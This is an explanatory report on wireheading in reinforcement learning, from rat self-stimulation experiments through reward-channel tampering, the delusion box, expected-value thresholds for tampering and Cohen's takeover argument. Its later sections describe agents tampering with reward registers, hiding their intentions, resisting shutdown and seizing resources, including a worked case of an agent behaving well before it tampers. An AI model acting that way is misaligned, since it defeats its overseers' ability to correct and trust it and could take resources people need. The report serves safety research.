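# Wireheading in AI agents: why large rewards invite tampering, and what simulations show

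## What does wireheading mean?

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is when an agent interferes with the machinery that produces its own reward. The agent gets a high reward without finishing the task. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which designers express a task as a numerical reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The word has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it for any tampering with the reward, while others use it only for tampering that makes the reward enormous. At least one news outlet has used it for an agent that did not tamper with anything.

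### From rats to machines

The term "wireheading" goes back to an experiment on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, showed that a rat will work when its only reward is a pulse of electric current in its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a much later review, the discovery began when Olds noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received stimulation. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself. X-ray images suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, but nobody definitively verified its position. The rats pressed a lever for the current about as readily as they would for a natural reward, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner,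 1954*, and Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was itself rewarding.

Olds (1958) measured the effect in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Each rat was placed in a box with a pedal that delivered at most half a second of current per press. With the current off, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and to as high as 7,000 for the most responsive brain sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to get more current. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without food endured for a meal.

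Retellings tend to exaggerate the story. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but the rat that pressed for 26 hours did eventually sleep. The effect also depended on where the electrode went. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times whether it had one hour a day in the box or 24. It is also doubtful that the current produced pleasure. According to *Seeking motivation and reward*, the same stimulation sets off sniffing and exploring, which fits an urge to seek better than it fits enjoyment. These details matter little for the analogy with machines, which rests on the fact that the current acted on the rat's reward system without the food or sex that normally activates it. One real difference is that the experimenters installed the rat's shortcut,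 while the worry about AI is that the agent will find or build one.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word in *Death by Ecstasy*, a 1969 story about people addicted to electric current in the brain. In AI, Yudkowsky's *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) listed wireheading among the topics of a long manuscript on safe AI design. The computer scientist Yampolskiy later recast it as the problem of keeping a machine's reward function intact.

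### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The probability of each new state depends only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a small simulated world of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

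An agent that looked only at the next reward would never cross the grid to fetch a diamond. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12% of its full value, and a reward of 10 at every step forever adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The discount keeps this endless sum finite, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) notes that a run without an end generally needs γ below 1. Because actions have uncertain results, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible futures, weighted by probability.

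Agents can pursue a high return in two ways. A planning, or model-based, agent uses a model of the world to predict where each possible course of action would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and picks the course with the highest expected return. A learning, or model-free, agent, as the term is used here, has no explicit model to plan with. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. Engineers also build hybrids of the two.

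The rat in the box resembles the learning agent. It hit the pedal by accident while looking out of the opening, searched the box eagerly after the first pulse, and by the second or third press had settled into pressing once or twice a second. A planning agent with a good enough model of the wiring could have worked out what the pedal would do before touching it. Such an agent can choose a form of tampering it has never tried, as long as its model predicts the reward. A learning agent must first tamper by chance, because until then it has no tampering behavior to reinforce.

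### The path of a single reward

In the mathematics, the reward is given, but in a working system some device has to compute it, and that device is in the same world as the agent. Holtman gives the example of an agent whose job is to make paperclips. A sensor at the place of production counts the paperclips made at each time step and sends the count as a digital signal to the agent's computer, which stores it in input registers, small cells of memory that hold incoming data. The reward function reads the registers and returns a value to the part of the program that plans or learns.

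Everything between the paperclips and the final number makes up the reward channel. If people rate the agent's work, they belong to the channel as well. An agent with enough reach could interfere at any point along it:

| Point | Normal operation | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The agent makes paperclips | None; this is the task |
| Sensor | Counts the paperclips that exist | The agent alters the sensor so that it sends higher counts, or puts a picture of paperclips in front of it |
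| Input registers | Hold the count from the sensor | The agent writes a larger number into them |
| Reward function | Returns one point per paperclip | The agent edits the code so that it returns the maximum for any count |
| Stored reward | Holds the function's output | The agent overwrites the output |

Holtman describes wireheading through the sensor and through the registers, and regards the second as worse. An agent that tampers with its own registers may damage other parts of the computer, including any safety software. If the agent's model of the world includes the computer, the atoms between the input and output registers have very little effect on the predicted reward, so the agent might push some of them aside to reach the registers, and crash itself as a result.

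All of these interventions work because the observed reward can differ from the true reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The true reward, which Everitt and colleagues call the intended reward, is the score the designer intended the behaviour to get. The two normally agree. Doctoring the register raises the observed reward but leaves the true reward unchanged, or lowers it if the tampering takes time away from making paperclips.

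Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event increases its observed reward. This definition is purely causal and doesn't require the agent to crave anything. By this definition, an agent that maximises observed reward will often have an instrumental goal to tamper. The clearest exception is when the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because tampering then can't increase the reward.

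### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering with the reward channel into two kinds. Reward function tampering interferes with the function itself, through either its code or its output. Input tampering interferes with the information the function receives. In the paperclip factory, doctoring a sensor or register is input tampering, while editing the code or overwriting the output is reward function tampering.

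An agent can tamper with its reward function without physically altering its hardware. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so engineers often train them on people's judgements, and an agent can influence the function by influencing those judgements or the resulting updates. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and class it as a form of function tampering. Their examples of input tampering include a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

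They also build each type into the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. In the version for function tampering, two adjustable numbers set the reward for a diamond and for a rock. The designer intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The numbers start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks, but visiting a tile that represents the user corrects them. Each number also has its own tile, which flips it between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, its observed reward is 2, while its true reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If it had collected only the diamond under the corrected function, both rewards would have been 1.

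The input-tampering version doesn't change the reward function, which counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The view covers four tiles. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and the fake stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by collecting four fakes and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still counts correctly, but the diamonds it counts don't exist.

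Both types of tampering depend on what the designer assumed. Everitt and colleagues define function tampering as breaking one of the conditions under which the user expected the reward function to be correct. Editing the code breaks such a condition, and so does walking around the user tile to avoid a correction, even though the agent changes nothing by doing so. Input tampering means changing the relationship between the features that matter for the task and what the reward function receives, beyond the range that the designer intended. A robot can turn its head and change what its camera records without leaving that range, but holding a photograph in front of the lens is tampering, although the camera still records whatever is in front of it.

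To identify tampering, someone therefore has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer relied on, because a list of states, actions and rewards doesn't include that information. In the gridworld, for example, the tiles that flip the two numbers count as part of the reward function only because someone labels them that way.

### The delusion box

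*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) put the input side of the problem in its most general form. Every observation passes through a programmable filter, called the delusion box, before it reaches the agent. Part of each action the agent takes is a program for the box to run. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything.

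Ring and Orseau considered four planning agents with access to such a box. They modelled all four on AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and could not run on a real computer. The agents choose actions by the same rule but maximise different things: reward, the achievement of a goal defined by observations, correct predictions of the next observation, or knowledge of the environment. Ring and Orseau reached their results by theoretical argument, without simulations.

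For the reward-maximising agent the argument takes a few lines. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that its environment contains a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to output a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least p. If it does not use the box, it can expect at most p·r + (1 − p), and even that figure generously assumes a perfect reward in every environment without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

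p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns an average of 0.5 by honest work reaches this point at p = 2/3, and one that averages 0.9 reaches it at p of about 0.91. Ring and Orseau make the large assumption that the agent has explored enough for p to rise as high as the argument requires. The reward can be modest, though, since the box never gives more than 1, the same maximum that honest work could have earned.

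The goal-seeking agent uses the box when it can fake the observations that mark success faster than it can produce them by reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent has the box output something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because observations it writes for itself contain nothing new about the world.

A deluded reward-maximiser can still perceive the world, because it needs to overwrite only the reward in its observations and can leave the other information intact. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the information they receive from the world, so they can no longer perceive it. Ring and Orseau see a resemblance between the reward-maximiser and a human drug user, except that the agent loses none of its ability to reason or take in information. They also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's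 code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact. A wireheaded machine may therefore stay active and use its abilities to protect the source of its reward.

Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent and the reward function share the same observations, faking them deprives the agent of information it may need later, which somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper. If the reward function has a separate sensor, the agent can fake that sensor's input without losing this information, so input tampering becomes more attractive.

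### Where the definitions part ways

The sources disagree about which part of the reward channel the word "wireheading" covers. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use it for tampering with the evidence that the agent receives. In their example, a chess-playing agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but they argue that a sufficiently intelligent one will modify its sensors so that they always report 1. In their formal model, a judge observes the board and issues an inner reward, and the agent receives an observed reward r = d(inner reward), where d is a "self-delusion function". Without wireheading, d returns the inner reward unchanged. After the modification, d returns 1 whether the agent has won or lost. Everitt and Hutter treat agents that modify themselves as a related but separate problem,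 which they address in a companion paper.

By 2021 the meaning of the term had changed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention "wireheading" as a name for tampering with the code or output of the reward function, and put sensor tampering in a separate category. A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, narrows the term further to direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and lists changes to the reward function and changes to its inputs as two separate categories. One commenter under the post would group all three together, arguing that they all arise from the agent counting an intervention in the reward channel as a real improvement.

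Sources also disagree on whether wireheading requires a very large reward. Holtman writes that people in the field often use the term for tampering that implants very high reward values, by which he means values so high that even a 1% chance of success looks attractive. He cites a 2016 survey of open problems in AI safety for this usage, but the survey sets no condition on size. It describes an agent that assigns itself high reward by fiat, and its example is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) also sets no condition on size. It defines wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process, and its formal model caps rewards at 1.

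Holtman's usage requires very high reward values, so neither the chess agent with the rigged sensor nor the agent with the delusion box would be wireheading. The chess agent's fake reward, for example, is the same 1 that an honest win would bring. A ceiling on rewards would eliminate wireheading in this sense almost by definition, but could leave both agents unchanged.

In this report, wireheading means tampering with the reward channel, at any point, to obtain high reward. This broad meaning is more useful than Holtman's narrower one. "Reward tampering" means any interference by an agent with its reward channel, regardless of how much reward results.

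### A boat that did not wirehead

Reward hacking is broader still, covering all behaviour that scores highly without doing what the designer intended, with or without tampering. Its best-known example involves no tampering. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough.

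The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

The boat's reward channel was intact, although The Next Web (2021) told this story next to the one about the rats, as a case of what some researchers call wireheading. Both stories involve endless repetition for a reward that no longer serves its purpose, but in the boat's case the targets did fall, the game counted them correctly, and the agent received the count. DeepMind (2020) attributes the fault to the reward itself. Points for hitting objects along the way can make a task easier to learn, but here they changed which behaviour was best.

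Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking and formally distinguish it from other kinds. An action is task-focused if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world. It is wireheading if the agent uses it to change the observations in some other way, so that the same state produces a different reading. By this definition, the boat was not wireheading, because every point it scored came from a change in the state of the game. The chess agent was, because the same lost position now registers as a win.

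The remedies differ too. A better reward, such as points for progress around the course, would be enough for CoastRunners, but it would not help with an agent that can write any value into the register that holds its reward. That agent needs a design in which it cannot control the reward signal, or gains nothing by doing so.

Some cases are borderline. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as reward hacking. The robot altered no sensor or code, and moving the gripper is its ordinary job. But the camera's view no longer showed whether the gripper held anything, which is very close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by input tampering. Whether this counts as wireheading depends on how much variation in the camera's view the designers meant to allow.

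## Why would a very large reward tempt an agent that expects to fail?

A planning agent weights each possible return by its probability, so a plan that will probably fail can still rank first if the return from success is large enough. Holtman applies this to the paperclip agent, which can either make more paperclips or tamper with its sensor or input register. The factory limits how many paperclips the agent can make, but by tampering it can fake any count that fits in the register, such as Holtman's example of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He writes that a reward this large makes tampering very attractive even if the agent computes only a 1% chance of success.

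The agent needs no taste for gambling. A 1% chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has an expected value of 10⁹⁹⁹⁸, and no factory makes 10⁹⁹⁹⁸ paperclips.

### The success threshold

Let H be the return from honest work, T the return if tampering succeeds, F the return if tampering fails, and p the agent's estimate of the chance of success. The expected return from tampering is pT + (1 − p)F. As long as T is greater than F, this beats honest work when

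p > (H − F) / (T − F).

The right-hand side is the success threshold. Suppose the agent makes 4,000 paperclips a step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so that H = 4,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 400,000. Suppose also that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing (F = 0), perhaps because its operators switch it off, and that a successful attempt takes effect at once and lasts forever. The discounting then cancels out, and the threshold is the honest reward per step divided by the fake reward per step.

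| Fake reward per step | T | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 65,535 (the most a 16-bit register holds) | about 6.6 million | about 6% |
| 4,294,967,295 (the most a 32-bit register holds) | about 4.3 × 10¹¹ | about 9 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹³, or 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰² | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁷ |

Holtman's figure of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is far bigger than his argument needs. At a 1% chance of success, tampering has the higher expected reward once the fake reward is more than 100 times the honest one. Here that means more than 400,000 a step, which takes only 19 bits to store, so an ordinary 32-bit register is large enough. The usual double-precision floating-point format stops at about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and a program that tried to store 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in it would get "infinity". Every plan with any chance of producing that reward would then score infinity too, and the agent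 could no longer tell a good tampering plan from a nearly hopeless one. Software can hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ as an integer of about 33,000 bits, but few designers would choose that format for a paperclip count.

Delay weakens the temptation. If the agent has to prepare for 1,000 steps and makes no paperclips in the meantime, discounting shrinks T, the value of successful tampering, to about 0.004% of what it was. For the 32-bit register, the chance of success needed to make tampering worthwhile then rises from about one in a million to about 2%. For a fake reward of 10¹⁶, it rises only to about one in 100 million.

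### What the argument assumes

The size of a fake reward matters only if the agent's model represents the register as something its actions can change. Otherwise, the agent never considers tampering with it. Holtman's conditions for a reasonable learned model allow it to include knowledge of the agent's own hardware. Whether it does, and how accurate that knowledge is, depends on the details of the learning system. The model also determines how large a fake reward the agent expects. An agent that has only observed counts of around 4,000 might not predict that the register could hold four billion.

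The agent's choice depends on its own estimate of p, not the real chance. With a threshold of 4 × 10⁻¹³, the agent keeps working only if its model rules out successful tampering almost completely. Learned models are rarely that precise about events absent from their training data. An error far too small to matter for making paperclips could make the agent tamper, and it would then most likely fail and possibly break its own computer.

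The argument also depends on the agent being indifferent to risk. An agent that maximises expected return values a sure 400,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of 400 billion. Suppose it maximised the expected value of log₁₀(1 + return) instead. Honest work would score 5.6 and successful tampering with the 32-bit register 11.6, so the chance of success needed to justify tampering would rise from about one in a million to 48%. For a fake reward of 10¹⁶ it would be 31%, but for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ it would be about 0.06%, and Holtman's 1% chance would still be enough. A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so a large enough fake reward can justify tampering at any nonzero chance of success. This changes if the scale has an upper limit. If the agent scores a return G as G / (G + 400,000), honest work scores 0.5 and nothing can score more than 1. If failed tampering scores zero, no fake reward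 could then justify tampering with less than a 50% chance of success.

The temptation also depends on the largest reward the register can hold, which is why reward caps can discourage tampering. If the register had 12 bits and could hold no more than 4,095, an agent earning 4,000 honestly would need about a 98% chance of success before tampering offered a higher expected reward.

The penalty for failure also matters, though less than one might hope. Setting F = 0 already assumes that the agent earns nothing after a failed attempt. If failure instead wastes only one step before the agent goes back to making paperclips, F is 396,000, and the threshold for the 32-bit register falls about a hundredfold, to 9 × 10⁻⁹. The agent could also try again. To raise the threshold to 1%, a failure would have to bring a loss of about 4.3 billion, more than ten thousand times everything the agent could earn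 honestly. A penalty that is large compared with the honest reward may have almost no effect if the fake reward is much larger than either.

### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic appears in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a reward tomorrow. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and he would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

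The success threshold gives the same answer. Keeping the wallet corresponds to honest work, so H = 1, T = 10¹⁸ and F = 0. The threshold is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and Pascal's estimate is a hundred times higher. In Bostrom's story, Pascal admits beforehand that his utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for him, has no upper bound, and that he rejects risk aversion and discounting. Every quantity in the story is finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, the older argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God.

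Early in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying back ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of paying back 2,000 times, because he doubts that the man has that much money. This defence works if the probability shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows, since a bigger promise is then no more tempting. The mugger gets around it by claiming magical powers. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* gives a more general reason why the defence can fail. The most common ways of formalising Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the program that describes it. They ignore how long the program runs and how much memory it uses, and a short program can describe an enormous number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, while 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing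 that many 3s. The extra symbol makes the hypothesis only slightly longer, and so only slightly less probable, but makes the prize vastly bigger.

Pascal's defence, that larger promised rewards are less likely to be delivered, is even weaker for an agent that tampers with its reward register. If the agent can write to the register at all, it can write the largest possible value about as easily as 4,001, so its probability of success, p, barely depends on the size of the reward. The agent also doesn't have to trust a stranger, and p may be far larger than 10⁻¹⁶. However, the register can only hold a finite value, while the mugger can always promise more.

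*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a version of Pascal's mugging in which the victim is a paperclip-maximising AI. Someone tells the AI that he controls an infinite universe and will destroy a vast number of paperclips there unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. The AI would give in even if it put the probability that he was telling the truth at around 10⁻¹². It might change its own utility function to make itself immune to such threats. That would be a strange cure for wireheading, because an agent that can rewrite its goals to avoid bad bargains could also rewrite them so that every outcome counts as a success.

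### The trouble with unbounded utilities

The puzzle belongs to a family of problems that arise when utilities have no upper limit. The oldest is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a half chance of playing the game also has an infinite expected value, as does a version with every prize doubled. Expected value therefore can't rank these three gambles, though anyone would prefer the whole game to half a chance of it. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises the economist Robert Aumann's use of the problem to argue against unbounded utilities. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, then for any chance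 of winning above zero, some prize is good enough to make a gamble between that prize and death better than a long and happy life. The prize plays the same role here as the fake reward does in the success threshold.

According to *Evaluating the Infinite*, many decision theorists conclude that unbounded utilities are irrational. If utility is bounded, every gamble has a finite expected value, and for any given sacrifice, some probability of reward is too small to justify it. *Comments on Pascal's Mugging* quotes a related mathematical result that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. The drawback of a bound is ethical, because someone who accepts it can no longer hold that an additional happy life always adds the same value, however many others there would be. A designer of paperclip machines can easily accept this drawback, because the machine's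 reward doesn't have to express a theory of what makes the world good.

Another reply keeps the utilities and restricts the probabilities. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", under which the probability of every event times its utility must stay below some fixed limit. *Pascal's Muggle* objects that such a rule can make a person impossible to convince. Suppose a stranger offers to save 10^(10¹⁰⁰) lives for five dollars, and the listener starts with a probability below 1 in 10^(10¹⁰⁰) that he can. The listener should then go on disbelieving even after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. The axiom also fits a reward register poorly, because the agent would have to believe that large numbers are harder to write than small ones, roughly in proportion to their size, and it could disprove this by experiment.

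*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance as the general rule. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Honest work gives the paperclip agent a sure 400,000, while tampering gives it a 1% chance at 10¹⁸ and otherwise nothing. Honest work is more likely to reach 400,000 and tampering is more likely to reach 10¹⁸, so neither dominates. Applied to these two options alone, the rule allows the agent to tamper but doesn't require it.

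*Evaluating the Infinite* instead gives infinite gambles infinite values that shrink in proportion to their probability, so a half chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as the game itself. This restores a sensible ranking among infinite gambles but does not solve Pascal's problem, since a small probability of an infinite prize is still worth more than any finite amount. For the problem of tampering, bounded utilities are the most useful of these replies, and an engineer can also build them.

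### When the reward has a ceiling

A cap on the reward removes the long-shot gamble, but an agent may still have a reason to tamper, as with the delusion box. If rewards range from 0 to 1, honest work earns an average of r per step, and failed tampering earns nothing, then tampering raises the expected reward only when its chance of success exceeds r. An agent that averages 0.9 through honest work, for example, needs more than a 90% chance. An agent that expects tampering to fail will therefore leave its reward channel alone unless its honest prospects are even worse. An agent that expects tampering to succeed can gain from it, because successful tampering gives the maximum reward at every step, while honest work gives it only when the task goes well.

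Afterwards, such an agent can raise its expected return only by making the maximum reward more secure. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an agent that is already almost certain to receive maximum reward for the next million years. If some plan would raise that probability from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the agent picks it, because the plan makes the risk of losing the reward ten times smaller and the agent has nothing else to gain.

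*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) contains an early version of the worry that if a reinforcement learning agent took over the world and neutralised everyone who could threaten it, it could set its own reward to the maximum from then on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) developed this into an argument with explicit assumptions in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

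### The magic box and the camera

Their thought experiment gives the designers a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has no built-in model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect what it receives.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The reward equals the number on the box under what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera records under the proximal model. An agent that believed the distal model would try to make the world better, although Cohen allows that it might seek power to do so. An agent that believed the proximal model would try to control what the camera records.

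To find out which model is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can show the opposite, because the agent only receives what has passed through the camera. This is why Cohen and colleagues write that the agent can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward to signal that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

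The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* estimates how likely each is to fail for very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the problem. He deliberately biased the estimates towards optimism.

| Assumption | A case in which it could fail | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | A narrow task that an agent can do without working out what earns reward | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
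| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent designed to be pessimistic about the unknown | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever played chess | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| Testing the two models against each other is cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
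| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator for the whole task | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win | An agent not far enough ahead of humans | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tests the proximal model and adopts it, and the last two lead to one that can take control of its reward and keep it. Such an agent would compete with people for resources. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an agent that keeps trying to raise the probability that its camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans all threaten the camera, and the agent can always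 reduce the risk a little further by using more energy, including energy that people need to grow food.

The assumption about initial bias seems the least secure for existing systems. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess, so even a rational agent might never bother to test the second. Cohen replies that an agent doing useful work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. That is plausible, but it depends on how a future learning system would weigh hypotheses, which we can't determine from the thought experiment.

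One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the agent to have the bias. Trainers could hold sheets of paper in front of the camera and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the trainers would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that reward equals the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis is slightly more complicated, so enough such tricks might make the agent ignore it. Cohen said he would like people to investigate this.

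In the essay, Cohen also concedes that the original argument has a gap, because it assumes the agent can run the test. If the agent knows it has stopped seeing its rewards, the two models make the same predictions about everything it can observe, so it is rational to act on a weighted average of them. In the magic-box example, the agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also spending vast resources on making the world better. It would pursue both aims only because the reward runs from 0 to 1, so neither aim far outweighs the other. If the reward had no upper limit, the agent could imagine a sheet of paper with 10¹⁶ written on it, and the proximal model would dominate its plans even if it thought that model very unlikely.

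### The bear and the fish

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with an analogy. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. Once the cub is an adult grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and has no further reason to do tricks.

An AI agent's reward is a number stored in a computer's memory. Bengio and colleagues imagine an agent that has earned rewards for fulfilling many different requests. A simple agent learns to associate reward with doing as people ask. An agent that understands its own training may notice that a high value also appeared in a particular memory location after every success. If it can write to that location itself, it can give itself the maximum reward at every time step, even when it has no idea how to do what people want.

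They call this the only correct way for the agent to generalise from its training, but grant that the agent would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to foresee that tampering would work. Operators who noticed the tampering might switch the agent off, so to keep the reward coming, it has reason to preserve itself, gain power, and hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over.

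The bear example adds less independent support than it might seem to, because Bengio and colleagues rely on the 2022 paper for the claim that tampering is optimal, and its lead author, Cohen, is also one of their co-authors. They describe the paper's assumptions as mild. Cohen was less confident, and gave a 40% chance that at least two-fifths of the relevant agents would not meet the second assumption. The example does help explain why good behaviour in training offers little reassurance, since the cub that does its tricks may be too weak to take the fish. Whether training produces agents that pursue reward at all, rather than the tasks that earned it, is a separate dispute.

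### Would a wireheaded agent just sit there?

Changing a line of code to get the maximum reward could be part of an agent's best plan, but only together with steps to stop anyone from changing it back. The rat at its pedal suggests that an agent with the maximum reward has nothing left to do and is harmless, if useless. The hosts of Hear This Idea put a version of this to Cohen, saying that an agent would presumably change the code first because that looks much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that an agent which did only that would expect people to notice and shut it down. It would then get a day of maximum reward when it could have had a million years.

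His reply depends on how much the agent values the distant future. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 a step and tampering earns 1. If the agent tampers immediately, its operators switch it off after 100 steps. If it works honestly for 1,000 steps while it prepares, it then has an 80% chance of tampering safely forever and a 20% chance of getting nothing more. The expected returns are:

| Discount factor | Work honestly forever | Tamper at once | Prepare, then tamper |
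|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 100 | about 7,700 |

The agent with the lower discount factor tampers at once and gets caught, which causes its operators only minor trouble. The more patient agent behaves well for 1,000 steps and then tampers. If its chance of success after preparing were below about 50%, it would do better to keep working honestly. Patience makes an agent more useful for long tasks but also more dangerous, and designers may have trouble getting the usefulness without the danger.

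Cohen accepts that a short-sighted enough agent would not behave as his argument predicts. He also doubts that the argument applies to moderately capable agents, because an agent that can't take over expects people to switch it off as soon as it does anything that looks bad. But an agent that misjudges its chances might try to take over anyway.

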